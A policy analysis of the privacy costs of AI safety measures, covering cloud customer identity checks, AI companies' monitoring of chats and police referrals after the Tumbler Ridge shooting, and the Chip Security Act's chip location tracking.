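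CCIA argued that the department had no authority over dealings between Americans. It also doubted that the checks would work, since hackers can use stolen identities, and a presidential advisory committee had warned that KYC rules could enlarge the market for stolen identities. Some providers protect small businesses and civil society groups from cyberattacks for free, and CCIA expected the cost of the checks to end many of these services. CCIA had an interest in opposing the checks because its members would have had to pay for them, but its point about stolen identities is hard to dispute.

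Critics also feared the loss of anonymous computing. Most cloud accounts are only partly anonymous today, because providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method. The rule would have gone further by tying a foreign customer's verified name to a log of every visit. That log could endanger a dissident who runs a website on an American server if hackers stole the log or a foreign government obtained it from a local reseller. CCIA added that other governments might copy the rule to find journalists and human rights workers.

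The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the government to consider going beyond the rule, with broader checks on business customers. It argued that cloud companies ignore the harm that anonymous accounts do to other people.

Under the draft, providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports, if they ran a programme to detect and stop abuse. CCIA preferred this approach, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw potential in it if providers got due process before losing an exemption (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation*, 2024). But it is not clearly better for privacy, because providers would monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour and, when granting exemptions, the department would consider how willingly a provider helped the police.

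The rule never took effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not finalized. The government has since repealed Biden's order, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The repeal removed the basis for the training reports, but it did not settle whether the department might revive the basic identity checks, because those came from Trump's order.

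That history matters for the necessity claim because the most intrusive part of the proposal came from the cybersecurity order, nearly three years before the AI order. A rule meant to unmask hackers has to cover small customers, since a hacker needs only a cheap server, but a rule about training frontier models can ignore those customers because training one takes thousands of chips.

### A student and a firm

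California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check only customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model", which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. It would also have needed the ability to shut down that customer's computing.

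Suppose that a student rents one H100 chip for a 48-hour weekend, and a firm rents 10,000 of them for 90 days. On the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used, each chip performs about 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

student: 1 chip × 172,800 seconds × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

firm: 10,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At early-2024 prices, the student would pay roughly $50 and the firm about $23 million.

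| | Student | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Universal check (2024 rule) | Gives personal and payment details; if abroad, must also verify identity, and the provider logs each visit | Gives the same details and those of its main owners; if foreign, the provider may also have to report its training run |
| Threshold near GPT-4's level (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | No check | Full check |
| SB 1047's threshold (10^26 FLOP) | No check | Probably no check |

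The student would have to repeat that weekend about 390,000 times to reach the threshold at GPT-4's level. The firm would set off the 50 per cent warning on day 39 and reach the threshold on day 78, although the provider would know the size of the order from the start. With 10,000 chips, the firm would need about 13 months to reach SB 1047's threshold. These figures are the best argument for narrow checks, because ordinary customers use hundreds of thousands of times less computing than even the stricter threshold allows. But a high threshold also has a drawback, since SB 1047 would probably not have covered a firm that could train a model as large as GPT-4.

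The firm could also evade the lower threshold by splitting its order among five providers. Egan and Heim want providers to catch this by comparing customer lists, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. The comparison would give each provider some knowledge of its rivals' customers, and antitrust law might restrict such sharing.

### What happened in banking

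A compute threshold would tempt customers to split their usage, much as a reporting threshold led bank customers to split their deposits. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Regulators barely enforced this rule for over a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by breaking up their deposits to stay under the limit, and Congress made that a crime.

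Bank monitoring also produces many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The banks want lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up, but most alerts evidently concerned people who had done nothing worth reporting. Checking a few dozen very large compute customers would produce few such errors, because staff could examine each case. Automated monitoring of millions of cloud accounts might well produce many false alarms, as it has at banks.

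The scope of the banking rules has mostly grown. The Treasury extended its money-laundering rules to investment advisers in 2024. In June 2026, regulators proposed requiring companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, to check their customers' identities (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). Both steps support the claim that such rules expand, although they extend the rules to more kinds of financial business and not to unrelated purposes.

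Anti-money-laundering rules are sometimes relaxed. Bloomberg Tax's *Anti-Money Laundering Rule Delay Plan Clears White House Review* (2025) reported a plan to delay the rule for investment advisers by two years, to 2028. In March 2025 the Treasury also exempted American companies from a new requirement to report their owners. Both measures benefited businesses rather than ordinary account holders.

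### The Remote Access Security Act

New checks on cloud customers in the United States are now most likely to come through export controls. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one. According to Kharon, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that providers may need a licence if they know that a Chinese customer's AI work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That guidance relied on public information and what customers volunteered, so it required much less checking than the 2024 rule.

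The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology as it does physical exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the legislation was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

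The Act would raise the same sorting problem as the 2024 rule. The number of people affected would depend on the regulations. The student would be exempt if the department required licences only for large clusters of advanced chips, but not if it required them for any use of a controlled chip. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow and recommends expanding it. A broader definition would close loopholes, but without a compute threshold it could also cover more small customers.

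### Showing a passport to use a model

AI companies have introduced identity checks of their own. OpenAI runs a programme, now called Daybreak Access, that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account. People who do not meet this requirement keep ChatGPT but return to standard access.

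Organisations that apply must supply extra identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI has also used identity checks more widely. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected developers to need photo ID and proof of which organisation they belonged to.

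Anthropic's identity check covers more than hacking. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification* reported that users would need an ID such as a passport or driving licence for "certain capabilities", and that the company called this part of "routine platform integrity checks". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and a selfie, while Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and for how long. Anthropic rejects student cards and digital IDs, so a person without a physical government document cannot pass.

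Identity checks for restricted models are easier to justify than a universal check on cloud customers. A company that wants to offer hacking abilities only to defenders has to know something about who is asking for them. It could vet organisations instead of individuals, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but that would exclude independent researchers. The claim that checks are necessary is therefore largely true when access is given to selected individuals. The loss of privacy is limited to people who want the restricted abilities, as long as companies don't extend the checks to ordinary use. But police with a subpoena can demand customer details that a company would not otherwise have collected.

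The checks also become less useful as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones, because people can download open-weight models without proving their identity. A government that still wanted to identify the users would have to turn to the companies that rent out chips. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a threshold designed for training would miss most of those users, and the government would be under pressure to check every customer.

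## Monitoring what users type and reporting it to the police

AI companies examine what their customers type into chatbots and, in a small number of cases, report it to the police. This practice comes closer to surveillance of individuals than any other in the dispute over AI safety, and companies began it without any AI safety law requiring them to.

### From a typed message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT and when it reports users to the police. Software first checks for signs of threats, weapons development and other banned uses, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), blocklists, and AI models that reason about a conversation's meaning. When the software flags something, trained staff read the conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case,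 ban the user or pass the case to investigators. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Investigators see only a limited subset of cases, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In 2025, the German news site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat, including those of paying customers. OpenAI had not answered when heise published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. OpenAI probably scans all or nearly all chats, because software can find a rare message only by going through the ordinary ones too.

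Anthropic and Google also combine automated checks with human review. Under its 2025 policies, Anthropic removed a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but it could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven years. Google disconnected some Gemini chats from users' accounts, let human reviewers read them, and kept them for up to three years even if users deleted their history. Both companies' privacy policies allow them to give data to the authorities to protect someone's safety.

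### Weapons, hacking and ordinary violence

Companies treat a question about making a pathogen differently from a threat to shoot someone. For biological weapons, the main defence is to block the answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that check conversations as they happen, and OpenAI built a similar two-stage filter for its ChatGPT agent that July. These filters work without identifying the user, because a person who gets no answer gains nothing from the model.

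That works less well against someone who keeps rephrasing the question or spreads it over several accounts, so companies also look for repeated attempts and ban the people behind them. OpenAI has said it may notify the police in egregious cases.

Detecting hackers requires more monitoring of particular accounts, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated the accounts, banned them, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. No single request would have revealed the whole campaign, which helps explain why Anthropic later insisted on keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days.

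Refusing to help does little to prevent ordinary violence, because a person planning a shooting needs little help from a chatbot. A company that wants to prevent the attack has to tell someone. The most intrusive part of the system therefore comes from ordinary crime prevention and has little to do with catastrophic risk. Critics can reply that the same logs, reviewers and police contacts would serve either purpose, and that a safety law pushing developers to detect misuse gives them another reason to keep all three.

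OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since introduced alerts that may notify parents when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress, but parents cannot read the chats.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Most users learned about police referrals from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about mental distress published on 26 August. In a short passage, OpenAI said that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported that people were "incensed".

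Two months earlier, OpenAI had made this kind of decision about a user in Canada. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to DW, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home before attacking a secondary school. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that another 27 people were injured.

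The best first-hand source on OpenAI's part is a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

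The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. A company that wants to enforce its bans therefore has a reason to verify every user's identity, even though it bans only a few.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision, because the messages are not public. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reported on a vivid account of the chats in the magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for details of how the shooter had used its products, and in September ordered it to produce them. OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

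O'Leary's letter does establish that the software found the account eight months before the attack, so scanning more messages would not have changed the first decision. A lower threshold for calling the police would have changed it, but could have saved lives only if the police had then acted effectively.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI lowered its threshold for considering a police referral, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account under the new protocol. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so some of these changes began before the shooting became a scandal.

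Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to do more. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The minister was asking a private company to review old private conversations under a looser standard than the one it had applied when people wrote them. This is good evidence for the extension claim, though the purpose was still to prevent violence.

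OpenAI has also extended what ChatGPT itself looks for. It tested "safety summaries", which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about the person they describe.

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), by the law firm Osler, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. Companies would also have to publish their criteria "if any" for notifying the police, along with statistics on their notifications, but Osler lists no duty to report anyone.

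Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues in an Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions that companies will monitor everything anyway, because they cannot recognise a dangerous message without examining a vast number of lawful ones. Because penalties can reach 3 per cent of global revenue, he also expects companies to report doubtful cases to the police.

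Neilson is partly right. A chatbot already processes each message to answer it, so it could interrupt a conversation without storing it or showing it to staff. But the bill also requires companies to keep whatever records are needed to determine compliance, and a company facing a large fine would want proof that its system had reacted. The fear about police referrals has less basis, because the bill would penalize a company for failing to interrupt or to disclose its referral criteria, and a company with none would only have to say so. Published statistics would also help privacy by showing how often companies report people.

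The bill is still unfinished. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) wrote in November that a committee would begin at least 16 hours of hearings that month, and that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. He expects it to force millions of Canadians to prove their age to use social media, but not to use chatbots. A separate "lawful access" bill on police powers was also still before Parliament in late November, when a Senate committee amended it to strengthen its privacy safeguards (Bronskill, 2026, *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*).

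Lawsuits may do more than either bill to increase reporting. Victims' families filed seven against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia then sued in California over what its attorney general called the company's "failure to notify law enforcement" (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, a company could have to pay far more for failing to report a user who goes on to kill than it usually would for reporting an innocent person by mistake.

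### A million false alarms

Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are really planning an attack. The software detects 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

planners flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

innocent people flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is planning anything. The software is very accurate by ordinary standards, but people who are planning something are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

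This is why companies use human reviewers. Suppose strict reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and keep 90 per cent of the planners flagged. Suppose also that lenient reviewers, who worry more about missing a planner, clear 95 per cent of the innocent people and keep 99 per cent of the planners flagged.

| Stage | Innocent people | Planners | Planners as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 999,999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
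| Flagged by software | 1,000,000 | 990 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Referred by strict reviewers | 10,000 | 891 | 1 in 12 |
| Referred by lenient reviewers | 50,000 | 980 | 1 in 52 |

Lenient review finds 89 more planners than strict review and reports 40,000 more innocent people to the police, or about 450 for each extra planner. OpenAI moved in this direction when it loosened its criteria, but nobody outside the company knows the real numbers. The reassessment of a year of flagged messages that Solomon requested could help reveal them if OpenAI published the results.

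A large company could afford to have people review flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, about 90 full-time reviewers could read a million in a year. The greater burden is on the people whose private conversations a stranger reads, usually without their knowledge. Under retention rules like Anthropic's, the company can also keep these conversations longest.

The example assumes that the software makes one decision per user. If it classified each conversation separately, with the same error rate and independent errors, a user who had 100 conversations a year would have a 9.5 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If every user had that many conversations, about 95 million people would be falsely flagged each year.

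Referrals that find 891 people planning attacks could still save thousands of lives. Many people would accept 11 mistaken police visits for each correct one if the visits were calm conversations at the door. They would be less willing if armed officers broke in, or if every visit left a permanent police record. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Global News that, with "appropriate thresholds", Canada can protect people from imminent harm while respecting privacy. But raising any threshold to report fewer innocent people also means missing more attackers.

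### How governments obtain chat logs

Police can also ask for conversations that no company has flagged. OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests requires American officials to have at least a subpoena for account information and a warrant for what the user typed. They can ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court's approval. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing data unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, it may disclose data without a legal order.

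The warrant rule matters because the US Constitution may not fully protect chat logs. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but under the *third-party doctrine* it gives weaker protection to information that people voluntarily share with a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend the doctrine to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life.

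In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails. A chat log can reveal even more than emails, which is a good argument for requiring a warrant for it too. Prosecutors could answer that a chatbot company receives the message itself, while an email provider only carries it to someone else. The Stored Communications Act adds some protection, but Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and remote data storage in mind. Users are therefore relying partly on company policy, which the company can change.

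The Fourth Amendment also does not stop a company from searching its own servers and voluntarily reporting what it finds to the police, which makes referral easy. But the amendment does limit what an American legislature could require. If a law forced companies to search every chat, courts might treat them as agents of the government and throw out evidence they gathered without a warrant. The federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them.

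Canadian law is more protective in one respect. Neilson notes that the Supreme Court recognises a reasonable expectation of privacy in electronic communications even when they pass through another company's systems. Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. Before the bill appeared, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) warned that regulating AI companies in response to Tumbler Ridge could "easily facilitate routine state surveillance of private conversations". A voluntary referral raises a similar concern, because the police receive messages they might otherwise have needed a judge's permission to read.

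### Monitoring that reveals less

Companies can learn how people use their models without reading individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in a 2024 paper. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, so analysts see only patterns shared by many users.

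Clio can discover misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating spam, even though no single conversation looked suspicious. Staff had to trace the pattern back to the accounts to ban them, so the privacy protection depends on who is allowed to do that. Clio is also badly suited to finding one person planning a shooting, because it discards small groups of conversations to avoid exposing individuals.

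Short retention is a simpler protection, because nobody can steal, subpoena or reassess a conversation that no longer exists. If OpenAI had deleted all flagged chats after 30 days, it could not have carried out Solomon's request, and investigators would have had less evidence after the attack. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves, and the obligation lasted until September.

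A company could also run the classifier on the user's device and receive a report only when the classifier finds something. In 2021, Apple planned to do this for known images of child abuse, but it later abandoned the idea after critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material. Scanning on the device keeps innocent messages off the company's servers, but it puts a scanner inside a private device, where a skilled owner may be able to disable it.

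Encrypted processing keeps the scanner on the server but prevents staff from reading the conversations. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests on sealed hardware designed to keep no user data after it answers. Such a system could block dangerous biological answers without revealing who asked. But a reviewer would need to read a conversation to tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning a murder. If the system releases only flagged chats for review, other users keep their privacy, but the million innocent people in the earlier example still lose theirs.

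### Models that run at home

All this monitoring depends on messages passing through a company's servers, so it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer. Many people value these models for that reason. But the largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so most of their users go through a hosting company, which could monitor them as OpenAI does.

Critics infer that monitoring mostly catches careless people, while serious attackers switch to unmonitored models. If so, Howard's argument about licensing also applies here, because preventing that switch would mean banning open models or inspecting private computers.

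The inference goes too far for ordinary violence. After being banned, Van Rootselaar used another account with the same company. That is only one case, but people in crisis often don't plan carefully, and a system that catches some of them is useful even if it misses others. That benefit doesn't require searching home computers.

The critics have a stronger case about a model that could help one person kill millions, because catching only careless users would not be enough. If governments did not stop such a model before publication and insisted on monitoring its use at home, they would have to put the scanner on each user's computer. Owners could delete the scanner, so governments would also have to require computers whose owners cannot change the software.

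## The Chip Security Act and tracking where chips are

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, an export-control bill that would make companies show where some of their chips are. The bill is aimed at smugglers, and some AI safety advocates support it. It applies only to data-centre chips that leave the United States, so the main worry about surveillance is that the same system could later track chips inside the country, including chips that individuals own.

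### How restricted chips reach China

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters can still sell many of these chips to buyers in other countries, and some of those buyers pass them on to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

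The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse, presumably for inspectors to count, and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. In another case, the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $280,000 each, so they were more likely complete servers than single chips.

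Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's (2026) *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His cosponsors included Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

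The June version covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that are designed or marketed for data centres. High-end gaming cards are therefore exempt, even if someone uses them in a data centre. Ordinary central processors and network switches are also exempt. The duty applies when someone exports a covered chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country.

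The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited country. It could choose from several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them
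- ping-based checks, which estimate a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its replies
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If the bill became law in December 2026, the department would have to send Congress its recommendations by about July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by December.

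The Commerce Department could also keep a register of the location and current end-user of every covered chip abroad. Anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips might have to supply information for the register.

Within two years of enactment, the department would have to study improvements, such as better protection against tampering. It could make them mandatory for exports up to two years after that, so some requirements might not apply until the end of 2030.

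Under its final clauses, the bill does not direct the department to require features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips in the United States. These clauses do not ban such measures, and the department would keep its powers under other laws.

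### How the bill changed

The bill's sponsors rewrote much of it after May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July, shows many of the changes.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that nobody has diverted a chip |
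| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year; includes checks on a chip's workload and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Due in two years; mentions neither |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce judges appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them |

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version the committee approved in March required Commerce to include the reporting duty in its final rule, while the June version only allows Commerce to do so.

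Most of these changes reduced the burden on industry, and some also reduced the potential for surveillance. Unlike a location check, which shows only where a chip is, a workload check would examine what the chip is doing. The June version could still lead to a study of workload checks because it lets the department examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, along with a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and new limits on chipmaking equipment. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, had urged Congress to leave such measures out to protect the chip industry. The last holdout was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, but on 3 December Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip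 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he now supported the measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which version of the Act would become law.

### Measuring distance with a clock

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signature in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

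Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km away. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in any Chinese province.

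A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so a chip that is where it should be, across town, might take 30 milliseconds to answer. From that time, the formula allows any distance up to 3,000 km, which includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, but a poor connection may still prevent it from clearing the chip. If Commerce required a report for every chip that companies could not clear, many of the reports would probably concern faulty networks. Both the March and June versions therefore allow a reasonable time to fix or recheck the mechanism before a report is required.

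The servers also have to be in suitable places. Guangzhou is only about 800 km from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 10 milliseconds could still be in southern China. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, a signal would travel 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

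A 1,000-km radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. A 20-mile radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, small enough to identify a city but not a building. In both cases, the exchange with the server also reveals which chip responded and that it was switched on and connected, but not what the chip was computing, whose data was on it or who was using it.

This protects privacy but leaves a large gap in enforcement. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip passes every location check because it has not moved. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also leave a small device in Malaysia to answer pings on behalf of a chip in China. Ping-based checks therefore work only if the key is very hard to steal.

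### Whether it works, and whether it is enough

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in tracking being considered feasible.

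The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar case with better evidence. It quotes Nvidia saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already run on H100 chips. Chips already send their owners data on temperature and power use, so the group argues that adding location would take little extra work. Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The group calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. It also notes that the bill lets companies use audits for sites with no internet connection.

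Nvidia then did much of what its trade association had called potentially infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it said, without giving a start date, that it would require *neoclouds* (firms that buy its chips and rent them out) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips and can verify their location and identity. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

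This largely establishes that tracking is possible when customers cooperate, but it does not show that the software can resist spoofing by a smuggler. A smuggler who removes the software instead leaves a clue, because Nvidia can see that a chip it sold to a neocloud has stopped reporting.

For an honest company, the main burden is delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, worries that new export rules will slow business with customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks. But he told Martin the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

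Rehman, who attends marches against AI extinction and has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. Because the audits are only "periodic", Rehman worries that a company might know when inspectors are coming and move incriminating equipment first. The dummy servers in the smuggling case suggest that this worry is realistic. They are also a good argument for pings, since a dummy has no secret key to sign a reply. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too slow and wants Commerce to be required to keep its register of chips.

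China objects for other reasons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang accusing the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu was responding to all three chip measures in the defence bill and did not mention the privacy of chip users.

### What the government would learn about people

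Those who would have to identify themselves are mostly exporters and the companies that buy their chips. The record would list each chip, its location and its end-user, and would normally name a cloud company but not its customers.

A private person could end up in the register by buying a used chip. For example, if a hobbyist in Berlin bought a second-hand H100, a data-centre chip, from a German company, the sale would probably count as a transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could then list the hobbyist as the chip's current end-user. Few people own such chips today, but more will as old ones become cheap. Registering only owners with more than a minimum number of chips would solve this, but the June version doesn't set a minimum.

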